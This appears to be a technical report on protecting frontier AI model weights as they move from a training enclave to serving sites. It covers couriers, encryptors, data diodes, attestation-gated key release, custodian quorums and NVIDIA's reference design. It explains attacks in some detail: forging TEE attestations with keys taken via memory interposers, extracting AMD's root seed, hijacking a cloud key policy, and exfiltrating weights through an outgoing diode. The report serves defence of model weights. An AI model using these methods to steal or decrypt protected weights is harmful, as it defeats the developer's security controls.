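The figures for drives assume that staff write the data, read it back to check it, and read it again at the destination, each at 1 GB per second. The diode speeds come from commercial products. Arbit (2024), a Danish maker, sells diodes for 1 and 10 Gbit/s, and Thales' *Elips Secure Diode* handles up to 25 Gbit/s. The diode times include 10 percent extra data for repairing errors. They cover only the transfer across the enclave's boundary, so the onward journey takes additional time.

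Drives compare better with network links as the amount of data grows. Ten drives in one case deliver 10 TB at an average of 1.7 Gbit/s, which is faster than the slower network link.

### Drives carried by couriers

Thiergart and colleagues require drives for large transfers between weight enclaves but leave the handling open. Existing government rules cover most of it.

The staff should use new drives. Thiergart and colleagues ask organizations to inspect critical hardware before its first use, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. The staff should inspect the drives in the same way, because they will be plugged into the packaging machine. Two custodians watch as the machine writes the encrypted files, reads them back and compares the hashes with the signed manifest. The custodians then seal the drives in a case and record the seal numbers.

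NIST's catalog of controls requires an organization to track media outside its controlled areas, document each transport and allow only authorized people to carry it out. A stricter option adds a named custodian, who may hand the drives over only to another named person. The resulting custody record should show who had the drives at every moment. US rules for classified material also require two layers of wrapping, each of which would show signs of tampering.

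Thiergart and colleagues require at least two authorized people in a Red Zone at all times. Applying that rule in transit means sending two couriers, so that neither is ever alone with the drives. Copying a 1 TB drive takes about 17 minutes, so a single courier could do it in a hotel room.

If the key travels separately, a thief who takes or copies the drives gets only the encrypted file. Tamper evidence is still useful because it gives the developer time to react. If a seal is broken on arrival, the developer can destroy that export's data key before any site has used it, encrypt the weights again under a new key and send new drives. The thief's file then stays unreadable as long as no copy of the old key survives.

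Drives can fail on the way, and the authentication tags show which parts are damaged. The couriers can carry a second set of drives, which is simpler than making another trip. If only one 1 GiB part is damaged, the enclave could send a new copy through the everyday channel, which would take 2.4 hours at 1 Mbit/s.

Data can get back into the enclave only on a returning drive. Each drive runs its own software, called firmware, which survives formatting. In 2015 the security company Kaspersky reported that an espionage group could rewrite the firmware of hard drives from about a dozen makers. A drive that had been plugged in at a serving site could carry an attack back into the enclave, so the safest rule is that no drive ever returns. The serving site copies the files, checks them and destroys the drive. US agencies grind classified solid-state drives into particles about 2 millimeters across.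 The site can confirm the delivery by telephone.

OpenAI used couriers to deliver a model to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designs nuclear weapons. *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* announced that OpenAI would work with Microsoft to install an o-series model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers there and at the Sandia and Lawrence Livermore laboratories. Joshua Keating, who visited Los Alamos in January 2026, reported in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* that an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases holding the weights of o3. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed on August 28 that o3 was running on Venado, which was by then on a classified network.

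So a developer has moved one of its best models by hand to a site that somebody else runs. It is less clear how well the weights were protected on the way, because neither Keating nor the laboratory mentions encryption, keys or what happened to the drives. The armed guards matter far more if someone who stole the drives could read them.

The delivery was also closer to a release than to a transfer between equals, because the weights passed from a company's security policy to a government's, which may well be stricter. The destination then changed after delivery. According to Vox, researchers first used the model for a wide range of science, and Venado moved to the secure network only in August. An approval that named only the machine would have covered two security domains within three months, so a manifest should also name the network and its accreditation.

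### A network link with two encryptors

A network link is much faster than a courier. It needs an encryptor at each end, a device that encrypts everything leaving the site and decrypts everything arriving. If a developer exported weights over the kind of two-encryptor link that Thiergart and colleagues allow only outside weight enclaves, the transfer would work as follows:

1. The sending machine passes the encrypted file, packet by packet, to an encryptor from supplier A.
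2. A's device encrypts each packet again, including its internal addresses, and passes it to an encryptor from supplier B.
3. B's device adds another layer and sends the packet over the public network.
4. At the serving site, a second B device removes the outer layer and a second A device removes the inner one.
5. The receiving machine gets the file as the packaging machine made it, still encrypted with the data key.

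The weights cross the untrusted stretch under three layers of encryption, each with a separate key. An eavesdropper sees only the outermost layer, the addresses of the B devices, and the timing and volume of the traffic. A sudden terabyte of traffic suggests that a new model is being moved and roughly indicates its size. The developer could hide this by constantly filling the line with meaningless data, but the line would then have to stay connected permanently.

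NIST warns in its catalog that using different suppliers also adds complexity, which can lead to mistakes. Thiergart and colleagues require the encryptors to meet at least Level 3 of 4 in FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic hardware. The NSA certifies stronger encryptors, called Type 1, but only governments and their contractors can get them.

Errors on a link like this are easy to repair because the receiving machine reports which packets have arrived and the sending machine resends the rest. But these reports have to travel back into the training enclave, and other traffic can come the same way. The encryptors check that a packet comes from their partner device, but not whether it is malicious. An intruder who has taken over the serving site can therefore send specially built packets through the encryptors to try to exploit a flaw in the sending machine's network software. The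 serving site is probably easier to break into than the training enclave because it answers requests from customers.

Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore exchange weights over a network to train Chandler, a prototype model described in Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model*. Each laboratory trains a copy on its own data instead of pooling it with the others'. After each phase of training, NVIDIA's NVFlare software collects the three sets of weights, averages them into one model and sends it back to the laboratories for the next phase.

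Couriers would be a poor fit for repeatedly averaging copies of a model held at different sites. If one laboratory did the averaging, each round for a 1 TB model would involve moving 4 TB between the sites, with two copies sent to that laboratory and two averaged copies sent back. That takes 53 minutes on a 10 Gbit/s link and more than a day with couriered drives.

The three laboratories first signed a memorandum of understanding that covers data management and the protocols for transferring weights. NIST's catalog suggests such an agreement when information passes between organizations. The laboratories could reach one more easily than most companies could, since they all work for the same agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration.

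The laboratories want to keep their data to themselves, while a commercial developer worries most about the weights. But weights can contain memorized passages of the text they were trained on, so a laboratory that sends only its weights may be sending some of its data too. Sandia Lab News reports that researchers are still working to ensure that the model won't memorize or replicate the data. A guard could not determine whether the weights contain training data by inspecting them, even if they were unencrypted.

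### Whether a long-distance link can withstand a state

Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether encryptors can secure a long-distance link against attack by a state. Whether an export could ever go by network between SL5 sites depends on the answer.

The best argument for such links is that the US government uses them for its own secrets, which attract the same attackers that a frontier developer would face. The NSA's design for connecting networks at the same security level sends classified information across an untrusted network inside two nested, independent encryption tunnels. AES-256 has no known practical attack, and an attacker who got through both tunnels would still have only an encrypted copy of the weights.

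Independent layers of encryption also make an attack less likely to succeed. Suppose a state has a 10 percent chance of knowing a usable flaw in any one encryptor. If the flaws are independent, its chance of getting through two encryptors is 1 percent. But if both contain the same chip or software library, and the state has a 5 percent chance of knowing a usable flaw in that component, its chance of getting through is at least 5 percent, however many encryptors with the same component the developer adds. Buying from two suppliers therefore helps less if both buy components from the same third supplier.

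The objections to such links are mostly about the encryptors and the machines behind them. An encryptor's outer side is exposed to the public network whenever the link is up, and a state may have tampered with the device before delivery. Breaking into an encryptor could also be more useful to the attacker than reading the traffic, because it brings them closer to the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues themselves ask whether FIPS 140-3 Level 3 devices are secure enough against this attacker or whether only the NSA's Type 1 devices would be.

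Thiergart and colleagues also require all traffic from a weight enclave that leaves a Red Zone to run through a protected distribution system, a hardened conduit with alarms. Secure government facilities normally need one only for unencrypted traffic, but this rule covers encrypted traffic too, which suggests that they have little trust in encryption alone. A company can lay such a conduit between neighboring buildings, but it could hardly lay one across a continent.

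The case for network links is convincing about secrecy in transit but much weaker about the security of the enclave itself. The NSA's example shows that a state trusts the encryption, but a fast two-way line also gives attackers a way in and a way to take the weights out. That risk may be worth taking for some companies that train across several sites, because such training needs constant traffic, but exporting a model doesn't. At one new model every 40 days or so, a developer with ten serving sites would need about 90 courier trips a year, each taking about half a day. That is a modest amount of work, and it means the developer doesn't have to settle whether a link would be safe for the enclave.

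### A diode pointing outward

Besides the diode for incoming data, some developers may want one for outgoing data, so that an encrypted export can leave while nothing comes back. Products for this exist, such as ST Engineering's *Data Diode*, which is meant for sending files from highly secured networks to external ones.

The Thales diode component that enforces the one-way transfer contains no electronics or software and needs no power supply, so an attacker has nothing to reprogram. The computers on either side of it still run ordinary software. The file continues from the outer computer over a network or on drives, and anyone who intercepts it there gets the same ciphertext as before.

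Without a return path, the outer computer cannot request missing packets, and some will always be lost in a transfer this large. A terabyte fills about 700 million ordinary packets. Losing one in a million would leave about 700 missing, enough to spoil roughly half of the 932 parts.

Diode software therefore sends extra packets in advance, which is called forward error correction. Knogin's *Eurydice Data Diode* describes software that uses Reed-Solomon codes or similar ones for this. For every 200 packets, the sender might compute 20 more so that any 200 of the 220 can be used to rebuild the original data. If more than 20 are lost, the receiver can't rebuild that group. Staff at the outer computer can then read the numbers of the failed parts over the telephone, and the custodians send those parts again. The simplest solution is to send the whole file twice, which takes another 15 minutes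 at 10 Gbit/s.

An outward diode protects the enclave from intruders who try to enter through the export channel, but it does not keep the weights in. ST Engineering's advertised claim that its product prevents data leakage can be true of an outward diode only for data on the external network. The diode passes anything the computers inside the enclave send, at full speed, so a disloyal engineer or a malicious program could send the whole model out through a 10 Gbit/s diode in 13 minutes.

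If an enclave has one diode for incoming data and a fast one for outgoing data, an attacker can steal the weights without a return path through either device. Malicious code can arrive hidden in a shipment of training data and send the weights out through the outgoing diode, even when both diodes are working correctly.

The developer can make this harder by putting a guard between two outward diodes, one carrying data from the enclave to the guard and the other from the guard to the outside. The guard receives the signed manifest first and then forwards only the encrypted parts whose hashes match it. Nobody outside can reach the guard over this path, and an intruder inside the enclave would have to defeat the guard or obtain the custodians' signatures. But the guard runs software, so this protection is weaker than a hardware cap on speed. A fast diode would also break the SL5 draft's rule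 on physical media.

A diode may be most useful together with couriers. The enclave sends the encrypted file through the diode to a separate writing station in the next room. The station fills the drives, so no drive connects to a machine that holds readable weights. When the drives are full, the two custodians unplug the fiber and lock it away until the next export.

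## Releasing the decryption key at the destination

The serving site receives a terabyte of encrypted weights that it can't read. The data key arrives with them in wrapped form, and only the key service can unwrap it. The key service first needs evidence that the requesting machine will protect the weights.

### The exchange, message by message

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a basic exchange that most designs follow. With the nonce that commercial versions add, it works like this:

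1. The site's operator starts the serving program inside a TEE, and the hardware measures the program as it loads.
2. The program contacts the key service, which replies with a nonce, in this case a random number that it will accept only once.
3. The program creates a temporary key pair. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it, and the private key stays in the TEE's memory.
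4. The hardware signs an attestation that covers the measurements, the nonce and the temporary public key. The program sends it to the key service with the wrapped data key.
5. The key service verifies the signature and compares the hardware, firmware and program with its approved values.
6. If everything matches, it unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the temporary public key and sends it back.
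7. The program decrypts the data key and uses it to decrypt the weights, checking the authentication tag of every part.

All these messages pass through the host computer, which an attacker may control. TLS, the web's standard encryption, protects the connection, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a bug in the TEE's TLS software could let the host intercept it. Even then, the host would see only a data key encrypted for the TEE. Because the key pair is temporary, an attacker who records the reply and breaks into the machine after a restart can't decrypt it. Like the wrapped keys in the package, the key pair should use a quantum-resistant method.

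Ortiz explains in a talk that the open-source version of this protocol splits the exchange into three requests. The TEE first requests a nonce, then submits its evidence and receives a signed token, and finally presents the token to get the secret. A developer can therefore have one service verify attestations and another hold the keys.

Cohere, an AI company that uses attestation in a hosting product, groups the checks under three questions: whether the hardware is genuine, whether its configuration is secure and whether it is running the expected code. Each check stops a particular attack:

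| What the key service checks | What an attacker could do without the check |
|---|---|
| The nonce is the one it just issued | Replay an attestation recorded before the machine was altered |
| The signature traces back to the chip maker | Imitate a TEE with ordinary software |
| The maker has not revoked the chip's certificate | Forge attestations with a signing key leaked from that chip |
| The firmware version is still approved | Reinstall old firmware with a known flaw |
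| Debugging is off and the confidential mode is on | Read the weights with maintenance tools |
| The program's measurement is on the approved list | Run a modified program that writes the decrypted weights to disk |
| The attestation covers the temporary public key | Attach their own public key to a genuine attestation and receive a data key they can read |
| Both the CPU and the GPU pass | Pair a genuine GPU with an unprotected CPU and read the weights on their way to the GPU |

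The last check is easy to leave out because a GPU can attest on its own. Intel's attestation service supports both arrangements, but Intel considers it more secure to attest the two together.

None of these checks shows where the machine is. An attacker could buy the same model of server, run the approved program on it and pass every check, then attack the hardware in their own laboratory. The key service should therefore approve only chips whose certificates staff recorded when installing them. Fortanix, which sells key-management software, includes the region among its conditions for releasing a key. But a chip can't measure its own location, so a region rule depends on somebody's record of where the chip is.

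The checks also depend on the approved list being correct. If an attacker has tampered with the machine that builds the serving program, the developer may approve a malicious version, which will then pass attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a reproducible build, in which two parties compile the same source code separately and compare the results. The key service's code needs as much care, since an error in how it verifies signatures could let any program obtain the key.

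Test settings are another risk. NVIDIA's *Attestation* gives steps for a trial installation of Trustee, an open-source key service. The trial's client tool sends fake evidence, which Trustee's default policy rejects. An engineer who relaxed that policy to get a test working and forgot to restore it would leave the key service accepting fake evidence.

### Where to run the key service

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the key service: the cloud provider's key-management service, a machine belonging to the model's owner, and the serving TEE.

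The cloud provider's service is the most convenient. Some of these services can already check attestations from the provider's TEEs, and the wrapping key never leaves the service, so an attacker can't copy it. But an attacker who gets permission to use the key doesn't need a copy, and administrators can grant that permission by editing the access policy.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over a developer's administrator account at AWS, Amazon's cloud. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, looks up which key protects them, and edits that key's access policy to give themselves permission to decrypt. AWS then decrypts the weights for them. The attacker doesn't have to break the encryption, and they don't have to forge an attestation because the edited policy no longer requires one.

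A correct policy is not enough if too many people can change it. An attacker could change it using a leaked access token, a hacked workstation or one recruited employee. The provider could also bypass the policy, since it runs the machines behind the service. A developer who uses TEEs to keep the weights from the provider would then be trusting that provider with the key.

Running the key service on the developer's own machine avoids this. It stops an attack through the cloud account and lets the developer set stricter rules for changing the policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that it eliminates the risk of a hostile policy edit, but that seems too strong, because the developer's machine also has administrators who could make one. The developer also has to secure a connection over an outside network and build a service that protects its keys and validates attestations correctly. Existing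 software such as Trustee reduces that work.

If the key service runs inside the serving TEE, the wrapping key can be created there and never leave. The developer can also make the policy part of the measured program, so that editing the policy changes the measurement. This is the hardest option to build. Some TEEs have no permanent storage, so a key created inside them is lost when they shut down. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention keeping the key in the encrypted memory of a TEE that is always running. If that TEE crashes, the site can no longer unwrap its data keys. A second TEE with its own key pair would protect against that, if the developer wraps each data key for both TEEs.

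Trustee can run on a local server, with a trusted third party or in another enclave, according to Confidential Containers, the open-source project that maintains it. The project is still developing official support for running Trustee inside its own confidential containers.

### Passing a key from one TEE to another

For SL4 and above, RAND requires the key to originate inside a TEE and stay there, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that these levels effectively require a key service inside the TEE. That works for a model that stays in one place, but an export involves at least two TEEs, one in the training enclave to encrypt the weights and another at the serving site to decrypt them. If the data key could never leave the first TEE, the second couldn't decrypt the weights. Generating the key at the serving site wouldn't help, because the key would then have to leave that site's TEE for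 the training enclave to encrypt with it.

An exporter therefore has to read the rule more loosely. The data key may pass between TEEs, but it must never exist unencrypted outside one. The handover could work as follows:

1. The packaging TEE in the training enclave issues a nonce, which staff send to the serving site.
2. A key-service TEE at the site creates a key pair and returns an attestation that covers the nonce and its public key.
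3. The packaging TEE checks the attestation against values that the custodians have signed.
4. It encrypts the data key with the site's public key. The result is the wrapped key that travels with the package.
5. When a serving machine at the site starts, the key-service TEE checks its attestation and passes it the data key, encrypted for that machine.

The site's private key never leaves the TEE that created it, which satisfies even the strict reading. Only the data key moves, and the enclave stays within the outbound cap because it sends out just the nonce and the wrapped key, a few kilobytes at most.

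To apply the strict rule to stored weights too, a developer could have the serving site decrypt the package once and re-encrypt it with a data key generated there. This takes about 17 minutes at 1 GB per second. A thief who later obtained the old data key couldn't use it to decrypt the site's stored copy, but could still decrypt any copy intercepted in transit.

Each handover adds a place where an attacker could steal a key. With ten serving sites, the packaging TEE and ten key-service TEEs, one per site, have all held a release's data key before any serving machine starts. If an attacker had an independent 1 percent chance of breaking into each of these eleven TEEs, their chance of breaking into at least one would be about 10 percent. Every serving machine that loads the model also receives the data key, which raises the risk further. The key-service program should refuse to pass keys to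 other sites, so that an attacker who takes over one site's serving program can't use the key service to enroll a new site.

### Approval by several custodians

The policy edit in the AWS example works because one account can change the rules. The developer can prevent such an edit by programming the key service to accept a new policy only if, say, three of five custodians have signed it. The custodians' public keys should be part of the measured program, because otherwise an administrator could replace them with keys the administrator controls.

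Suppose an attacker has a 5 percent chance of compromising each custodian, and these chances are independent. The probability of compromising three or more is:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012, or 0.12 percent

The factors of 10 and 5 count the ways to choose three or four custodians out of five. If each custodian is available 90 percent of the time, the same formula gives the chance that at least three can sign:

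10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.991, or 99.1 percent

Other rules do better on one measure but worse on the other:

| Signatures required | Chance that an attacker can approve a change | Chance that the custodians can |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 90% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 81% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 97.2% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 99.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 91.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 59% |

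Requiring three of five custodians is both safer and more available than relying on one custodian, two of two, or two of three. Requiring four of five is about forty times safer than three of five, but the custodians would be unable to act about one time in twelve. That might be acceptable for approving a new site, which can wait a day, but not for an urgent security update.

These figures are optimistic because real custodians are not independent. They may use the same model of signing device or work in the same office, and an executive trying to meet a launch date could pressure all of them. If there is a 1 percent chance that a shared weakness compromises all of them, the total risk rises from 0.12 percent to about 1.1 percent. Giving the custodians devices from different makers and placing some of them outside the product's chain of command would help more than adding a sixth custodian.

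The risk also grows over time. If the 5 percent is an annual risk and nobody notices a compromised custodian, each custodian has a 14 percent chance of being compromised within three years, and the chance that an attacker controls at least three is then 2.3 percent. This is a good reason to replace custodians and their signing keys regularly.

The custodians can't approve every key release. If a site has 200 serving machines and each restarts once a month, the key service receives almost seven requests a day. It makes more sense for the custodians to approve each new model, site and version of the serving program, and to let the key service handle restarts under those approvals.

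### Limiting when a key can be used, and where

For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when a machine needs to decrypt the weights. An attacker who gets into the network at any other time can't send it requests. If a developer exports a new model every 40 days and connects the service for one hour, attackers can reach it about 0.1 percent of the time.

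If the key-release service is kept offline, a machine that fails at night can't restart until staff connect the service. The developer can instead divide the work between a central service and one at each site. The central service approves new sites and releases, and stays offline between exports. Each site's service stays online for restarts, but it has only the keys for models served there and can't approve anything new. Spare machines with the model already loaded would also reduce the number of urgent key requests.

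Using a new data key for each release limits what one stolen data key can open. The developer should also give each site its own wrapping key, so that an attacker who steals one can unwrap only the data keys sent to that site. But if every site received the same encrypted file, the data key for that release still opens every copy.

A developer can prevent that by encrypting the weights separately for each site. Ten sites and eight releases a year would require 80 data keys a year, which is easy to automate. The benefit is modest because every site has the same weights, so an attacker needs to compromise only one site. But separate keys let the developer cut off one site without disturbing the others and trace a stolen data key to its site.

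Approvals should also expire. The key service has to enforce the expiry, because an old key can still decrypt the same data. A developer could approve each release at each site for 30 days and renew the approval while the site still serves the model. If staff forget about a closed site, it then loses access automatically. The key service needs a clock that an attacker can't set back, because an earlier date would make expired approvals valid again.

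Developers also need to remove old programs from the approved list. Suppose they find a flaw in the serving program and install a corrected version, but leave the old version's measurement on the list. An attacker can start the old version on genuine hardware. Its attestation is valid, so it receives the key, and the attacker can use the flaw to read the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" and describe such attacks as potentially devastating.

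Removing old versions can make it harder to keep the service reliable. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* tells operators to preserve the previous approved measurements when they update a program, so they can go back if the new version fails. If the update fixed a security flaw, those are the same measurements an attacker would need. The developer can archive them but should take them off the active list and require the custodians' signatures to put them back.

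### NVIDIA's reference architecture

NVIDIA has published a worked example of this process in *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Kubernetes*, last updated in June 2026. It is for AI developers who want to run proprietary models on their customers' machines. Kubernetes is widely used software that assigns programs to machines in a cluster. The design's open-source software stack had its first general release in May 2026, according to NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*.

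The developer encrypts the model, signs the serving program and writes the policy for releasing the key. The customer's staff prepare the machines. Kubernetes starts the program inside a small virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer whose memory the hardware encrypts. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, an agent in the VM obtains a nonce (a number used only once) and collects evidence about the CPU, the GPU, the program and the rules it runs under. Trustee checks all of this and, if the checks pass, releases the key over a secure channel. The verifier rejects old evidence, unexpected firmware, disabled security features and GPUs in an unapproved state.

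Much of the design is meant to keep the key away from the customer's administrators. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* forbids storing it in Kubernetes' built-in secret store or on any disk the host can read. Under NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling*, staff can restart or replace a failed program in an emergency but cannot access unencrypted keys. If their repair changes a measured component, the key service stops releasing production keys until somebody reviews and approves the new measurement.

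NVIDIA also requires a log of every attestation and key release, with the program's identity, the policy version, the time and the decision. The developer should receive a copy that the customer can't edit. If a site has 20 machines and each has started once, the log should show 20 releases, and a 21st would need an explanation.

NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* describes tests to run with a harmless key. The system should release the key to an approved program, but refuse if the program's image has changed, the GPU is not in confidential mode, the verification data has expired, or the key service is unreachable. Refusing in the last case protects the weights, but it also prevents every restart during a key service outage.

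The weakest point is whoever administers the key service. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* assigns the approved values and the key store to a "key-release authority" and says that the design does not protect against a compromised administrator there. A dishonest administrator could presumably approve a malicious program to run on sound hardware, much like the attacker in the AWS example. The document also excludes two kinds of hardware attack, physical attacks and side channels, the latter of which reveal secrets through effects such as timing.

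This matters more in a second version of the design, for ordinary virtual machines without Kubernetes. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* for that version, the developer loads the keys and the release policy into a key service on the customer's premises. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* uses Fortanix's products for this service and says the developer should control the key policy while the customer controls the infrastructure.

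Pattern Labs and Anthropic object to such arrangements, arguing that if anyone other than the model's owner runs the key service and only software enforces the policy, that party can technically decrypt the weights. NVIDIA's open-source design requires hardware protection for the key store, which makes the key harder to copy. But the key store still releases the key whenever its policy allows, so the developer should require several custodians to sign every policy change.

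NVIDIA's guide covers only a test installation of Trustee and refers readers to the open-source project for a production one. A frontier developer would need to run Trustee redundantly and connect it to an external key store, but NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* notes that the first release covers neither.

The supported hardware also limits how large a model can be. A 1 TB model needs several GPUs working together. The first release supports several NVIDIA B200 GPUs in one confidential VM, but it supports several H100s or H200s only in a mode that gives all the machine's GPUs to a single VM. NVIDIA validated the Fortanix version on the RTX PRO 6000, which has about 96 GB of memory, and only one of these GPUs is supported per VM. A developer that also serves models on Amazon's or Google's chips would need separate approved values and verification software for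 those chips.

### Verifying attestations offline

By default, the key service relies on other companies' servers to check attestations. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a workflow in which Trustee sends GPU evidence to an online NVIDIA service and may use a similar service from Intel. A serving site that handles public requests could reach these servers, but its key service is safer without an internet connection.

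NVIDIA runs three online services that an isolated site has to replace. The first verifies evidence. The second supplies reference manifests, which list the correct measurements for each version of NVIDIA's firmware and drivers. The third reports whether NVIDIA has revoked a certificate. Running NVIDIA's verifier locally replaces only the first service, because the verifier still looks up manifests and revocations online.

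An isolated site therefore needs:

- verification software on its own machines,
- the root certificates of the CPU and GPU makers, which are the starting point for checking signatures,
- reference manifests for every approved version of firmware and drivers,
- recent revocation data for every chip,
- the developer's approved measurements for the serving program, signed by the custodians,
- a reliable clock, to tell whether any of this has expired.

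NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a product for such sites, Trust Outpost, which stores the manifests and revocation data on the premises. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to use it. Without one, staff can download the data elsewhere, check the signatures and bring it in through a data diode.

The stored revocation data is always somewhat out of date. Suppose staff deliver it every week and each delivery is valid for two weeks. If NVIDIA revokes a chip the day after a delivery, the site accepts that chip for another six days, or for almost two weeks if an attacker blocks the next delivery. A shorter validity period would reduce this risk, but one late delivery could then prevent every machine from restarting. When the developer learns that a chip has been revoked, it should also send the site a signed order to block that chip immediately.

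A site that verifies GPUs offline still relies on NVIDIA's signatures, though not on its servers. An attacker with the company's root signing key could make a fake GPU look genuine to an isolated site as easily as to a connected one.

### What happens when a developer withholds the key

In NVIDIA's tests, disabling a model's key makes decryption fail the next time the program starts. A program that is already running has the decrypted weights in memory and doesn't need the key again. The developer has to rely on the site's operator to stop it, and an operator who has fallen out with the developer may refuse.

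The developer could write the serving program to erase the weights and the data key unless the key service regularly renews its permission. Requiring renewal after a set number of output tokens, for example every billion, would be more reliable than a time limit, because the host may be able to pause the program or interfere with its clock. The program's measurement would show that this limit was in place when it started.

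No such rule affects weights that a thief has already copied in unencrypted form. That copy will run on any suitable machine without the data key, the key service or a TEE. Encrypting the model again with a new key would protect the new files from someone who had stolen only the old key, but it would not affect the unencrypted copy.

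## How far the attesting hardware can be trusted

A key service releases the data key based on a chip's signed statement about itself and its software. An attacker who can produce that signature without a protected machine gets the key and doesn't have to defeat the encryption, the couriers or the custodians.

### From a key in the chip to a signed statement

NVIDIA has published little about how its GPUs produce the signature. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, pieced the process together from experiments, patents and the open-source part of NVIDIA's driver. They added detail in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026). On an H100 GPU, it works roughly like this:

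1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret, the device identity key, into the chip's fuses. Only a security processor inside the GPU can use it.
2. NVIDIA certifies the matching public key. Further certificates link it to the company's root key.
3. When the GPU starts, it mixes its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key, and the device identity key signs a certificate for it.
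4. The attestation key signs a report with 64 records, each containing the hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration.
5. The verifier follows the certificates up to the root and compares the hashes with NVIDIA's reference values. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, so a tampered driver can't substitute a false one.

Intel's and AMD's processors have similar chains. Intel has two kinds of TEE, SGX for single programs and TDX for whole virtual machines. Both rely on a "provisioning certification key", unique to each machine, which certifies the keys that sign attestations. AMD's SEV-SNP, which also protects virtual machines, derives its signing key from a secret seed in the chip and the chip's firmware version.

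A valid signature on an attestation report proves only that the signer had the chip's signing key. An attacker who extracts that key from one chip can write a report that describes a correctly configured machine and sign it on a laptop. If the report includes the attacker's own temporary public key, the key service encrypts the data key so that the attacker can decrypt it. The attacker still needs a copy of the encrypted weights but doesn't have to enter the serving site.

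The attacker can also choose which chip to attack, and can still succeed after destroying several. If the key service accepts any genuine chip, it is only as secure as the weakest chip model on its approved list.

### Attacks through server memory

In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks that extract secrets using an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a server's processor and its memory.

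The attacks exploit how server processors encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that identical data at the same address always produces the same encrypted bytes, as long as the encryption key stays the same. An observer can see when a value repeats and sometimes work out what it is. Intel's older TEE for personal computers varied the encryption with every write, but it could protect only 512 MB of memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) notes that Intel gave up varying the encryption to support up to 1 TB.

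| Attack | Cost of equipment | Products affected | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX on servers with DDR4 memory | A key that signs SGX attestations |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with the newer DDR5 memory | An Intel provisioning certification key, and a signing key from inside an AMD virtual machine |

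All three attacks require physical access to the server. Chuang and colleagues also needed control of its operating system, which TEEs are supposed to withstand. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment for such an attack at about $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron. The Intel machine they attacked was up to date, so a key service that required current firmware would have accepted the machine's key.

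Researchers have already used the WireTap attack to obtain a secret from a key-release system. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, they extracted a signing key in under 45 minutes. They then used a forged attestation to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its data encrypted, and received the secret that its members share. A data key that decrypts the same model at every serving site would be just as exposed to this attack.

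Chuang and colleagues also got past NVIDIA's attestation without extracting a key from a GPU. They combined a forged Intel attestation with a genuine NVIDIA attestation from another computer. The software they tested accepted the pair even though the work ran without any TEE protection. Requiring both the CPU and the GPU to pass would not have stopped them, because both signatures were valid.

Protecting attestation keys alone doesn't solve this for a developer. In a separate test, Chuang and colleagues took an application's private key from an SGX program's memory. An attacker at a serving site could presumably take a data key from a processor's memory similarly.

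Neither Intel nor AMD plans to mitigate the attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, and lists the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon server processors and Xeon 6 as the platforms the new research covers. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also calls such attacks out of scope and says the company plans no mitigations. A real fix would need new hardware. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update could not change the memory encryption of existing processors.

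### Extracting AMD's root secret with software

In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), Shen and Qin extracted a root attestation secret from an AMD processor without opening the server. They attacked EPYC Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP. The attack needs no special equipment, but the attacker must have full control of the host's software and be able to replace its firmware, which is often possible through the server's remote management controller.

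AMD designed the signing key so that a flaw in old firmware would not endanger newer versions. In simplified form, the secret for firmware version v is

secret(v) = the root seed, hashed 255 − v times

Version 10 therefore gets a secret that the processor has hashed 245 times, and version 11 gets one hashed 244 times. Version 11 can hash its secret once more to get version 10's, but version 10 can't reverse the hash. An attacker who breaks into old firmware can't sign as a newer version unless they obtain the root seed, which would let them compute every secret.

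Shen and Qin first ran their own code on the chip's security processor, using a flaw that AMD had announced in 2021 without technical details. They then found that AMD had protected the fuses that hold the root seed against reading but not against writing, and used this to recover the seed. With the seed, an attacker can forge reports for any firmware version, including versions that fix the original flaw.

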